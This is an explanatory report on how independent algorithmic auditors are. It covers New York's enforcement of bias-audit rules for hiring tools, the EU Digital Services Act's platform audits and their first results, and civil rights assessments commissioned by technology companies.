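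Timko and Schmidt say in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Both work for DCI, one of the three largest auditors in this market, and DCI gains business if employers expect stricter enforcement. Neither account gives the number of potential violations that concerned independence. The department never established that the 17 were violations, and it would not commit to investigating them all.

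Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the 32 companies came from those lists. Neither the city nor the state could therefore have found a hidden audit by reviewing these companies. The comparison shows that the department missed possible defects in documents that were already public.

The state also tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's information line, about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Job seekers would also struggle to complain because they rarely know whether a tool has assessed them.

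The department responded that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to handle complaints better and review bias audits more closely. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the department could act without a complaint but rarely did.

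The department has since changed leadership. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City*, a law firm alert from November 2026, expects more aggressive enforcement under Commissioner Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and a larger budget and staff. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The forecast concerns the agency's work in general and does not establish that the department has fined anyone under Local Law 144.

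### How much client payment explains

The shortage of published audits is very weak evidence about the effects of client payment. If the city had paid for every audit from a public fund and assigned the auditors itself, but left the rest of the law unchanged, an employer could still have decided that the law did not cover its tool and never asked for an audit. Twenty-three of the 26 employers that replied to Consumer Reports gave that kind of answer, and some of them were surely right. Public funding also would not have made the department check more websites or answer more complaints.

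Selective publication has more to do with who holds the finished report than with who paid for it. An employer could keep even a publicly funded audit private if only the employer received the report, while a client-paid auditor could send a copy straight to a public register. Groves and colleagues and Gerchick and colleagues both favor some form of mandatory submission to a register, by employers or auditors. Payment still matters under the present law, because the auditor works for the employer under a contract and has little reason to report a client that doesn't post its audit results.

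Client payment matters most when the auditor has to use judgement, such as in deciding whether to accept a small sample, pool an employer's records with others, use test data or call a result a pass. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to decide these questions in the client's favour. But lenient decisions could also have other causes, because the city's rules allow many of these choices, vendors control much of the data, and the auditors are new to the work. No study has compared client-paid auditors with others on the same hiring tool.

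Each auditor could disclose, without naming clients, how many audits it had completed under the law, how many contained a ratio below 0.8, and how many audits with and without such a ratio its clients had posted. Researchers could then measure selective publication directly.

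## How independent must a platform's auditor be under the Digital Services Act?

In New York, an employer that dislikes its bias audit can keep the report private, and this may go unnoticed. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes this much harder by requiring very large platforms to send every audit report to their regulators and publish a version of it. The Act also sets stricter conditions for auditors than New York does, but the platform still chooses and pays the auditor and is responsible for checking the auditor's independence.

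### Which services need an audit

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The European Commission designates services as very large when they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. It designated the first 19 in April 2023, including TikTok, Wikipedia, Booking.com and the Amazon Store. Smaller platforms share many of the same duties but don't have to be audited, a gap that Zornetta (2026) criticises in *Beyond Self-Reporting*.

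The audit covers all the duties in Chapter III of the Act. These include reporting accurately on content moderation, telling users how recommender systems work, protecting minors, and assessing and reducing risks to society. The auditor also checks any commitments the platform has made under the Act's codes of conduct and crisis protocols. Much of this work concerns AI, because platforms use algorithms to rank posts, target advertising and moderate content.

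### The conditions in Article 37

Article 37 requires the auditor to be independent of the platform and any company connected to it, and to have no conflicts of interest with them. It introduces three specific conditions with the words "in particular", so a firm could meet all three and still fail the general requirement.

The auditor must not have sold the platform non-audit services "related to the matters audited" in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023), which fills in the details of Article 37, gives examples of such services, including staff training, software maintenance, advice on internal controls, and a one-off test of a content moderation system. A consultancy that ran such a test in March could not begin the audit that September. Because audits are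 annual, a firm that audits the same platform every year can't sell it related services between audits.

This condition doesn't cover unrelated work, such as advice on payroll software, although a large enough contract might still count as a conflict of interest. Under the regulation, the condition should not exclude firms that audit the platform's accounts, so the same firm can earn fees for both the financial audit and the platform audit.

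Article 37 also addresses the familiarity threat by barring a firm that has audited the platform under the Act for more than ten consecutive years. The first audited periods began in August 2023, so no platform will have to change auditors under this limit before 2033.

Contingent fees are illegal, which they are not under New York's rules, but the Act sets no limit on fee dependence.

The auditor needs "proven expertise" in risk management, technical competence, and a record of objectivity and professional ethics. There is no licence or exam, but a platform can consider certificates, earlier audits, practical experience or academic publications as evidence. Several firms can pool their expertise, so an accounting firm may bring in a specialist in recommender systems, but each firm and subcontractor must itself be independent.

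### What the platform decides

Nobody outside the platform has to approve the auditor in advance. The delegated regulation requires the platform to check the conditions before selecting a firm, for instance by looking at past contracts, and to write guarantees of independence into the new contract. The European Commission's explanatory memorandum says it expects the platform's own compliance officers to review whether the platform has chosen properly.

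The contract must list the duties to be audited, each side's responsibilities, the contacts for data requests, the timetable and a procedure for settling disputes. The auditor attaches the contract to the report. The required terms do not include the fee.

The platform may negotiate the price, but it should not use contract terms or incentives to influence the auditor's methods, evidence, tests or conclusions. An instruction to skip a test would clearly break this rule, but the rule is harder to enforce when a low fixed fee leaves the auditor no time for the test.

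The following year's auditor also assesses whether the platform complied with Article 37 in the previous round. If the same firm did both audits, it has to judge whether the platform was right to hire it, which is a self-review threat. The regulation allows this as long as the report explains how the firm kept its assessment objective.

### How the auditor reaches a conclusion

The delegated regulation requires "reasonable" assurance, which it defines as a high but not absolute level. The auditor starts by estimating three risks for each duty:

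- Inherent risk: the nature of the service or the duty makes a breach likely.
- Control risk: the platform's own checks fail to prevent or catch a problem.
- Detection risk: the auditor misses the problem too.

A video app popular with children has a high inherent risk of failing to protect minors. If its internal checks are also weak, the auditor has to test more thoroughly to keep the chance of a wrong conclusion low. The auditor also sets a materiality threshold, the point at which errors are serious enough to change the conclusion.

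For every duty, the auditor must then test the platform's internal controls and analyse evidence such as documents and system logs. Direct tests of compliance, such as experiments on an algorithm, are required only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers such tests necessary. An auditor who finds the records convincing could therefore clear a recommender system without running an experiment on it. Under a fixed fee, an auditor who raises a doubt does more work for the same money and makes the client less happy.

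For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". These determine the overall opinion on the platform's legal duties. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, even if all the others are positive, so a platform with a single negative has a lot to gain from persuading the auditor to soften it. If there are no negatives but at least one conclusion has comments, the overall opinion is "positive with comments". The auditor gives a separate opinion on each voluntary code.

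The audit criteria come largely from the client. The platform must supply the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor bases the criteria on them. Suppose a platform has to act quickly on reports of illegal content and has set itself a limit of ten days. The auditor finds that the platform nearly always meets this limit, but thinks ten days is too slow. The regulation's preamble says that if an auditor considers a platform compliant by its own benchmarks but has remarks about them, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". The auditor could argue that ten days breaches the law itself, since the conclusion is about the legal duty, but it would then have to reject its client's reading of the law.

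When the auditor lacks the evidence to reach any conclusion, the report must explain why. The regulation has no fourth category for such cases and does not specify how they affect the overall opinion. X's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024) left out every duty for which there was too little evidence to give any level of assurance.

Evidence can be missing for innocent reasons, such as a system that kept no logs. A platform might also withhold records to avoid a bad finding, but this is risky because the auditor must assess whether the platform met its duty to cooperate with the current audit. A negative conclusion on that duty makes the whole opinion negative.

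### From contract to publication

Before the auditor begins, the platform must describe its internal controls, benchmarks, decision-making and relevant algorithms, and hand over any risk analysis it has done. It must then give the auditor access to the data, documents, staff, premises and test environments the audit needs, including information that its contractors hold. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* notes that only the Commission has comparable access and outside researchers get less.

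A platform's first report is due within a year of the start of the audited period. For the first 19 services, the European Commission gives deadlines between 28 August and 4 September 2024. The delegated regulation came into force on 22 February 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Delegated regulation laying down rules on the performance of audits*, so the rules took effect about halfway through the period those auditors had to examine.

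The auditor delivers the report to the platform, which must pass it to the Commission and its national regulator without undue delay. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor includes recommendations, and the platform has one month to adopt an implementation report on what it will do about them. The platform can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures it has taken.

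The audit firm Forvis Mazars pointed out that the draft rules did not say whether anyone would audit the implementation report. The final text does not mention such an audit either, but the following year's auditor must check the platform's compliance with Article 37, which includes the duty to produce that report.

The platform must publish the audit report and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit report. If the audit report arrives on 1 September, the implementation report is due by 1 October and the platform must publish both by 1 December.

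Article 42 lets the platform remove information from the public version if publication might:

- disclose confidential information about the platform or its users
- create significant security vulnerabilities in the service
- undermine public security
- harm users

The regulators still receive the complete report, with the platform's reasons for each redaction. The European Commission says that redactions should be exceptional and visible, for example as blacked-out text, so that readers can see how much is missing. A platform can't declare a whole report confidential. To redact a passage as confidential, it must show that few people know the information, that disclosure could cause serious harm, and that its interest in secrecy deserves protection. The Commission may treat an unjustified redaction as a breach of the Act.

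### Objections to the draft rules

The Commission published a draft of the delegated regulation in May 2023 and received 44 replies. One was *The DSA's Delegated Acts should strengthen a diverse auditing ecosystem* (2023), from AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two non-profits that investigate platforms without being hired by them. They worried that auditors would cater to platforms to keep their contracts. They asked "Who audits the auditors?" and noted that the Act has a far more elaborate system for vetting researchers who want access to platform data than for vetting auditors.

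The two groups wanted clearer criteria for auditors' expertise, and outside oversight of both auditors and redactions. They also proposed that vetted researchers be allowed to read unredacted reports, and that some of the supervisory fees platforms already pay should fund audits by groups with no contract with the platform.

Jaursch, Meßmer and Degeling (2023), of the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, argued in *Auditing platforms under the DSA* that the draft did not make clear how platforms should judge an auditor's independence. They also criticized using benchmarks and metrics to measure the probability and severity of risks to society, and wanted auditors to consult civil society and affected groups.

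Verfassungsblog's *Auditing Platforms under the Digital Services Act* reports that the European Contact Group, which represents the six largest professional services networks in Europe, warned that audit criteria would be subjective and inconsistent if no benchmarks existed or platforms developed their own. According to the DSA Observatory, large auditors also feared that writing the criteria themselves would weaken their independence and start a race to the bottom. They suggested that the Commission, an independent body or, for the time being, the platforms should write them instead.

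The final text relies on the platforms' benchmarks. According to Deloitte, which commented on the draft as both an adviser and an audit firm, the Commission removed, as numerous auditors and platforms had recommended, any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria for management's. Deloitte also said that the kind of remark an auditor makes about the benchmarks, and when, "can be explored" between the platform's management and its chosen auditor. This would let platforms negotiate with their auditors over these remarks, which are the only way an auditor can criticise a weak benchmark without giving the client a failing result.

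The DSA Observatory instead reads the final text as leaving the criteria to auditors. Auditors have a wide choice of methods, but the regulation's wording on criteria supports Deloitte's reading. Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation, quoted by Zornetta, compared the platforms' benchmarks to an "answer key" for marking their own homework.

The Commission adopted some of what the platforms' critics wanted. It required auditors to check platforms' public transparency reports for material errors, and kept the requirement that audits cover a full period, although some platforms had wanted them to cover a single date. The report template covers what each member of the audit team did, which is close to what Jaursch and colleagues had requested. But the Commission left platforms to vet their own auditors, and did not require auditors to consider evidence from civil society. It could not have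 used the delegated regulation to make someone else pay for the audits, because Article 37 requires the platform to pay.

### The case for letting platforms choose

Different platforms need auditors with different skills. A marketplace has to deal with illegal goods, while a video app has to consider what it recommends to children. A platform knows its own systems and can assemble an audit team to suit them. In 2023 the work was also so new that a public body would have had little evidence for choosing between auditors. The European Commission similarly defended flexible rules by saying that auditors needed room to develop good practices for very different services.

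Zornetta argues that few auditors have both the expertise and the independence the Act demands, so a regulator assigning auditors would also have had few firms to choose from. A platform that must find its own auditor can't blame the regulator for a poor one.

The European Commission describes audits as one of several sources that regulators can use, and it can investigate and fine a platform whatever the auditor concluded. A lenient audit is therefore less dangerous than it would be if a positive opinion protected the platform from enforcement.

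The Commission also described the audits as consistent with good practice in other regulated sectors, such as financial services, but AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics cite financial auditing as a warning.

These arguments support having the platform pay for the audit and advise on the skills required, but they do not show that it needs to make the final choice of auditor. A regulator could ask the platform what expertise is needed, choose from the same small pool of firms, and bill the platform.

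## What have the platform audits found and missed?

The first 19 services published their audit reports at the end of November 2024, which let researchers compare how different firms had checked the same legal duty. Auditors often criticised the clients who paid them, but mostly over records, deadlines and internal controls. They said much less about how recommender systems behave and what harm those systems might cause.

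### Who audited whom, and the results

EY audited ten of the 19 services: Facebook, Instagram, five Google services including YouTube, Apple's App Store, Pinterest and Snapchat. Deloitte audited Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn and Zalando, and KPMG audited the Amazon Store, AliExpress and TikTok. Of the remaining two, X hired FTI Consulting and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, which also audits hiring tools in New York.

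KPMG counted the results of the first two rounds of audits in *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) and *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The audits included its own and those of its competitors.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
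| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look much harsher than the other results because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. According to a separate KPMG article, 18 of the 19 first-round opinions were negative, but that count includes qualified opinions, which are favourable except for stated problems.

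The percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, but Zornetta's article in a Rutgers law journal includes them. Zornetta's first-round figures for the 19 services add up to 1,063 duties met, 93 partly met, 39 not met and 110 without a conclusion. These results are more favorable than KPMG's, apparently because Zornetta counts as "partly compliant" some results that KPMG counts as negative. On the duty to report on disputes and account suspensions, for example, KPMG reports about 36% negative conclusions, while Zornetta lists one service out of 17 as non-compliant and six as partly compliant.

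The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% may reflect better compliance, but the second round also included four new services, and X had replaced an unusually critical auditor. Some results got worse. Negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge it.

As of 1 December 2026, some documents from the third round had yet to appear (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Later rounds should also cover ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, which the Commission designated in August 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

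### Duties left without a conclusion

In 53 of the 110 first-round gaps, the auditor gave no conclusion because the Commission was investigating the service. AliExpress had 19 of these gaps, Facebook and Instagram 14 each, and TikTok six. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* lists the duties that EY skipped for Facebook, including those on tools for reporting illegal content, complaint handling, manipulative design, the protection of minors, and the assessment and reduction of systemic risks. KPMG skipped TikTok's public archive of advertisements, among other duties.

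EY explained that the Commission's investigations might produce significant evidence against Facebook that EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, the accounting networks' association, had recommended withholding conclusions in many such cases. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, Albert (2025) suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

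EY's reason has some merit, since an auditor who promises a high level of confidence should consider that a regulator may know more. But Holznagel points out that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation, and that EY itself said Facebook had cooperated fully. EY could have reported what it found and warned readers about the investigation. FTI did reach conclusions on X's handling of systemic risks while the Commission was investigating the same duties.

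When auditors withhold conclusions, the Commission has no independent opinion on the duties it most suspects a platform of breaching. Albert warns that this could continue for years if a platform appeals.

The other 57 gaps came from missing evidence, including 30 at Booking.com and 18 at Zalando. LinkedIn had no documented list of the systems it used to produce its transparency report, and Deloitte could not devise another way to check the figures. Some gaps were not the platform's fault. Deloitte gave no conclusion on Zalando's duties towards out-of-court dispute bodies because the Commission had not yet published the official list of these bodies. Other auditors called similar duties out of scope or gave a positive conclusion, so readers can't safely compare services by counting their gaps.

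### Standards written by the client

EY's contract with Meta excluded "opinions of legal interpretation", and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Meta defined a timely decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. It counted users as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven violations in a year, and then blocked them for 24 hours. Holznagel found no case in the Facebook report where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

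An auditor can't conclude that Facebook acted in time without some view of what "timely" means. Accepting 72 hours is therefore an interpretation of the law, even though EY could reply that interpreting the law is up to judges.

This reluctance to interpret the law can hide a possible breach. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups complained that the option on Facebook and Instagram did not stay switched on. EY didn't mention this problem, an omission Holznagel attributes to EY's failure to work out what a real choice would require. FTI was more willing to set its own standard. It ran readability tests to decide whether X's terms were in plain language, and it disclosed the benchmark.

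A platform can still fail by its own standards. EY found that YouTube had missed its own four-day limit for 14% of the statements it had to send to the EU's public database of moderation decisions. Deloitte applied Zalando's methods to Zalando's internal data and got different numbers from those the company had published. Publishing the benchmarks lets outsiders see how lenient they are, although KPMG found that many were too ambiguous to test properly.

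Very different checks can lead to the same result when the law is vague and the platform supplies the definitions. The DSA Observatory compared eight first-round audits of how platforms let influencers label paid content. All eight services passed, although seven had a labelling tool and X expected users to type hashtags such as #ad. Deloitte sampled one video for LinkedIn. For Pinterest, EY described the labels on advertisers' posts but did not mention the "paid partnership" label meant for influencers.

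### Recommender systems and systemic risk

In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG made a similar statement about TikTok, and Deloitte about LinkedIn. EY did inspect documents and code, and confirmed that the main factors in YouTube's recommendations matched YouTube's public description. This is useful to a user who wants to know why a video appeared, but it doesn't show whether YouTube keeps recommending videos about extreme dieting to a teenager who has watched one.

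Auditors must run direct tests when they have "reasonable doubts". Holznagel argues that published research, press reports and whistleblowers' accounts should have given them such doubts about recommender systems.

Auditors handled systemic risk in much the same way, by checking the platforms' procedures. EY inspected YouTube's criteria for scoring the probability and severity of each risk, but its report gives no sign that it made its own assessment. The Act requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical impact. Albert notes that the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this. The auditors didn't say whether any particular feature should already have had an assessment.

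The rules are partly responsible, because they go into great detail about how auditors should examine a platform's process, although they also tell auditors to analyse whether its measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Auditors were slightly less reassuring in the second round than this attention to process might suggest. On the duty to reduce systemic risks, they gave 30% of services a positive conclusion, 43% a positive conclusion with comments, 9% a negative conclusion and 17% no conclusion.

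### How auditors tested the same algorithmic duties

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, used the first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to compare how auditors tested three duties that depend on algorithms.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
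| Let users change how recommendations work | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Show minors no advertisements based on profiling | Said YouTube separated minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no figures | Relied on the age users stated; Meta showed no advertisements to users it identified as minors | Gave no conclusion on the broader duty to protect minors, which was under investigation |
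| Allow no targeting based on sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Noted that contracts made others responsible for the data in a campaign | Tested that the system blocked advertisements with forbidden keywords |

These methods can miss different breaches. A keyword filter may stop an advertiser from openly targeting people with diabetes, but not from reaching them through the videos they watch. Facebook's and Instagram's reports were nearly identical in method and conclusions, although the two services have different users.

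Solarova and colleagues also noticed that KPMG admitted the limits of its tests and gave less favourable conclusions, whereas EY reached positive conclusions without publishing supporting figures. If this is common, auditors have a reason to be less candid. But four reports by two firms are too few to show that it is, and KPMG gave no conclusion on minors because of the Commission's investigation. The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential versions may contain EY's supporting figures. They did not test whether payment affected the results.

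They propose adding behavioural tests, in which software poses as users and records how the platform responds. To check for profiling of minors, for instance, they would:

1. Create accounts for users aged 14 to 17 and others for users aged 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, genders and countries.
2. Give each account a history by searching for and watching videos on its assigned interest, such as gaming.
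3. Use each account for up to an hour a day for 20 days, recording the advertisements it receives.
4. Compare how many advertisements match the assigned interest in each age group.

If minors do not receive significantly fewer matching advertisements than adults, the researchers would conclude that the platform is profiling minors. This rule could wrongly pass or wrongly fail a platform. If 50% of the adults' advertisements matched their interests and 30% of the minors' did, the difference would be significant with enough accounts, and the platform would pass even though it might still be profiling minors. If the figure were 5% in both groups, the platform would fail, although 5% might be no more than chance. A better test would compare the advertisements shown to minors who have watched gaming videos with those shown to minors who haven't.

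Outsiders can run such tests without being hired by the platform. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that each platform needs its own software, simulated users behave artificially, and other researchers have struggled to replicate studies of this kind. The tests also can't check a company's records or staffing, so Solarova and colleagues want them to supplement ordinary audits.

### Comparing the conclusions with outside evidence

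Auditors found errors in nearly every platform's transparency reports, which Zornetta takes as evidence that even reports required by law are unreliable without outside checks. They also missed some. In its transparency report, X disclosed 19,828 automated moderation actions for breaches of its terms, but the EU's database, which should hold an explanation of each decision, contained no entries in which X reported using automation. FTI nevertheless found X fully compliant with the duty to send its explanations to the database. Comparing the two public sources would have exposed the discrepancy, but Zornetta says few auditors made such comparisons systematically.

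FTI also concluded that X gave outside researchers the access to public data that the Act requires. In preliminary charges, the Commission accused X of failing to do so. This is the closest comparison between an audit conclusion and a Commission finding on the same service and duty. The Commission had been investigating X's transparency since 2023, so the periods overlap, but it may also have considered conduct outside the audited year.

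On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, partly because X's advertising archive lacked essential data and was hard to access. X had by then replaced FTI with BDO as its auditor. BDO's report, published about a week before the fine, gave no conclusions on matters under investigation, so it did not clear X on these points.

The same problem prevents a comparison for TikTok's advertising archive and Meta's tools for reporting illegal content. KPMG and EY skipped them in the first round, so if the Commission found a breach, it would show what the audits missed by skipping them but would not prove a conclusion wrong. The Commission fined Temu in 2026 over a risk assessment based on general information about online shopping, but Temu had not published an audit report by December 2025, so there was none to compare.

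The pornography site Stripchat received the only fully positive opinion of the second round, while FTI found that another, Pornhub, was failing to protect minors. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that the Commission reached preliminary findings against both sites in 2026, criticising their risk assessments and their reliance on users to declare their own age. Those findings agree with FTI's conclusion on Pornhub but conflict with the positive opinion on Stripchat.

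Stripchat's auditor may still have been right at the time. The Commission's findings are not final, and they may cover a later period than the audit. The Commission also published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, which state that asking users their age is not enough, so the auditor may have applied an earlier, looser standard.

Auditors and the Commission sometimes address different legal questions. In the second round, no auditor gave a negative conclusion on the articles about recommender systems, which require platforms to explain their recommendations and offer an alternative without profiling. The Commission criticised highly personalised recommendations in its 2026 preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, but its concern was addictive design. A platform could explain such a design accurately and still cause harm.

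### X's change of auditor

FTI was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation and advertising affected those risks. X said it had assessed the risks from its use of data in a separate document, which it did not produce. X also had a policy of leaving some borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this only as a way of reducing risk, without considering the risk of leaving the posts up.

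X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about the law, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO, which belongs to the European Contact Group and followed the group's guidance. BDO reached no conclusion on some duties and no negative conclusions on the rest, but it still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations.

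Albert thinks X replaced an inconvenient auditor with one it could expect to withhold judgement. The sequence of events fits that explanation, and X could have predicted the result from the association's published guidance. Price or a poor working relationship could also explain the change. In either case, X's power to choose its auditor mattered more than who paid, because X could have made the same switch if a public fund had paid both firms.

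### Negative conclusions about paying clients

X had paid FTI as well, so payment alone can't explain why other firms were more cautious. FTI also found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors in 2025, kept it as a client, and found it non-compliant again in 2026. It rejected the company's argument that site-wide age checks would push people to less safe sites.

Most of the 19 original services received a negative overall opinion in the first round, but only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second. AliExpress appears to have moved to FTI, the stricter firm, since Zornetta cites a December 2025 FTI audit of it. Wikipedia kept Holistic AI and went from no negative conclusions in the first round to the highest share in the second. KPMG's method may exaggerate this change, because KPMG applied Wikipedia's result for each article to every duty within that article.

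The larger accounting firms criticised clients too. Deloitte found that Booking.com had failed to meet 17 of its 80 applicable duties. Auditors sometimes object to a product's design as well as its paperwork. In the second round, one auditor gave a platform a negative conclusion on manipulative design because of its infinite scroll and time-limited offers.

Most negative conclusions concerned missing records, weak controls or late notices, which auditors can document without taking a position on disputed law. A platform can often fix these faults without changing its business. An auditor might prefer to criticise them for fear of losing the client, but also for fear of being sued or because of training mainly in financial auditing.

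After the audits of influencer labelling, YouTube promised to let people declare paid content when uploading videos from its mobile app, and Facebook promised a central list of the places where such content appears. X declined to add a label, arguing that FTI had already found it compliant. The share of negative conclusions about recommender systems fell from between 13% and 25% in the first round, depending on the duty, to zero in the second. KPMG cautions that auditors still found no platform whose internal controls in this area were mature enough to rely on alone.

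## What came of civil rights and human rights assessments that technology companies commissioned?

No law required the civil rights and human rights assessments described below. The companies decided whether to have them, who would do them, on what terms, and how much to publish. Most acted under pressure from campaigners, shareholders or their own staff. A company that commissions its own assessment can also cancel it or keep the report from regulators. X could do neither with its audit under the Digital Services Act, although it could replace its auditor.

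A civil rights audit examines whether a company's products and practices discriminate, usually in the United States. A human rights impact assessment covers a wider range of harms and can concern any country. Open MIC's *Microsoft’s 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector* describes the purpose of such an assessment as identifying harms, determining how far the company is involved in them, and finding ways to remedy and prevent them. Neither type of review has to end in a pass or a fail. The law firm Relman Colfax (2020) describes its work on Facebook's civil rights audit as part of its "civil rights counseling practice".

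| Assessment | Who pressed for it | Who did it | Scope | What the company published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, civil rights, 2018–2020 | Civil rights groups and members of Congress | Laura Murphy and Relman Colfax | The main Facebook app in the US | Three reports by the auditors |
| Facebook, Myanmar, 2018 | Critics of its role in violence there | BSR, a consultancy | Facebook's effects in Myanmar | BSR's report |
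| Meta, India, 2019–2022 | Civil society groups | Foley Hoag, a law firm | Meta's role in spreading hatred and incitement | Meta's own four-page summary |
| Meta, Israel and Palestine, 2021–2022 | Meta's Oversight Board | BSR | Content moderation in May 2021 | BSR's report |
| Google, civil rights, 2021–2023 | Lawmakers, civil rights groups and shareholders | WilmerHale, a law firm | Workplace, products, AI governance and social programmes | A report without privileged material |
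| Amazon, racial equity, 2022–2024 | Shareholders | Paul, Weiss, a law firm | Hourly workers in the US | The law firm's report |
| Microsoft, Gaza, first review, 2025 | Employees and the public | Microsoft and an unnamed law firm | Whether its technology had harmed people | A statement |
| Microsoft, Gaza, second review, 2025 | The same, after a newspaper investigation | Covington & Burling, a law firm | Whether Israel's military stored intercepted calls on its cloud | Statements and a summary |

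### What legal privilege adds

Law firms did most of this work, partly because they know discrimination law and how to run investigations. They can also offer legal privilege, which in the United States usually lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, even to an opponent in a lawsuit.

A company can keep a consultant's report private through a confidentiality clause in the contract, but a court can still order the company to hand the report over. Privilege usually protects a law firm's advice even then, though it doesn't cover the underlying facts and the client can waive it. Publishing part of the advice may waive privilege for the rest, so the company's lawyers have a reason to keep the public version short and general.

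WilmerHale's *Report On Google Civil Rights Audit* (2023) presents "key, non-privileged observations and recommendations" and says that it leaves out proprietary, confidential and privileged information. It doesn't mark where it omits this information, whereas redactions in a platform audit under the Digital Services Act are supposed to be visible.

Suppose a company's lawyers discover that its advertising system shows fewer engineering jobs to women. They could estimate the size of the problem and the legal risk in a privileged memo, and recommend in the public report that the company "strengthen its assessment of ad delivery". A reader of the report could not tell this recommendation from routine advice to a company with no such problem.

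Privilege may also make a company more willing to look for problems. Some of ORCAA's prospective clients refused an ordinary audit for fear of what it might find, and a company with that fear may agree to a privileged review.

### Facebook's civil rights audit

Facebook hired Laura Murphy, a former executive of the American Civil Liberties Union, in May 2018 (Ortutay, 2020, *Facebook civil rights audit finds 'serious setbacks' marred progress*). Megan Cacace of Relman Colfax joined her in leading the civil rights audit. At first, Facebook had not promised to publish anything and its top managers took little interest. Murphy and Cacace (2020), in *Facebook’s Civil Rights Audit*, credit pressure from advocates with changing both. The auditors interviewed more than 100 civil rights organisations, whose concerns shaped the audit's topics. Facebook gave the auditors three full-time programme managers,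 and more than 15 other employees spent part of their time on the audit.

In their final report, the auditors harshly criticised Facebook and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They wrote that Zuckerberg had elevated "a selective view of free expression" above other values. In May 2020, Facebook had left up three posts by President Trump. The auditors considered one hateful or violent and thought the other two would suppress voting. They argued that all three clearly broke Facebook's own rules, and called the consequences "devastating". They also wanted firmer commitments on algorithmic bias, and pointed out that Facebook was adding civil rights questions to product reviews, only one of which was mandatory.

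Facebook's civil rights audit is one of the best examples of paid auditors publishing findings that their client can't have wanted. The auditors may have done so partly because a mild report would probably have damaged their standing with civil rights groups. These groups had asked for the audit and given evidence to it, and by July 2020 some of them were organising an advertising boycott of Facebook.

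The auditors were not independent in the sense the Digital Services Act requires. Relman Colfax was helping to develop civil rights training for Facebook's staff during the audit, which could have disqualified it under the Act. Murphy and Cacace had also agreed to keep advising Facebook after the audit ended, but they still criticised the company severely.

Meta (2021), Facebook's renamed parent company, later counted 117 recommendations and actions from the audit. It said it had implemented 65, 42 were in progress or ongoing, eight were still under consideration, and it would not carry out two. These numbers don't show how much of the auditors' advice Meta took, because the 117 include steps Facebook was already taking when the auditors noted them, and Meta judged its own progress. Engadget reported that the undecided and rejected items included some of the most contentious.

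The audit led Facebook to broaden its policy against voter suppression, as the auditors had urged, and to create a civil rights team, which had nine full-time staff by late 2021. Other changes the auditors listed had different causes. For example, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or zip code when it settled civil rights lawsuits in 2019, and it might have done so without an audit.

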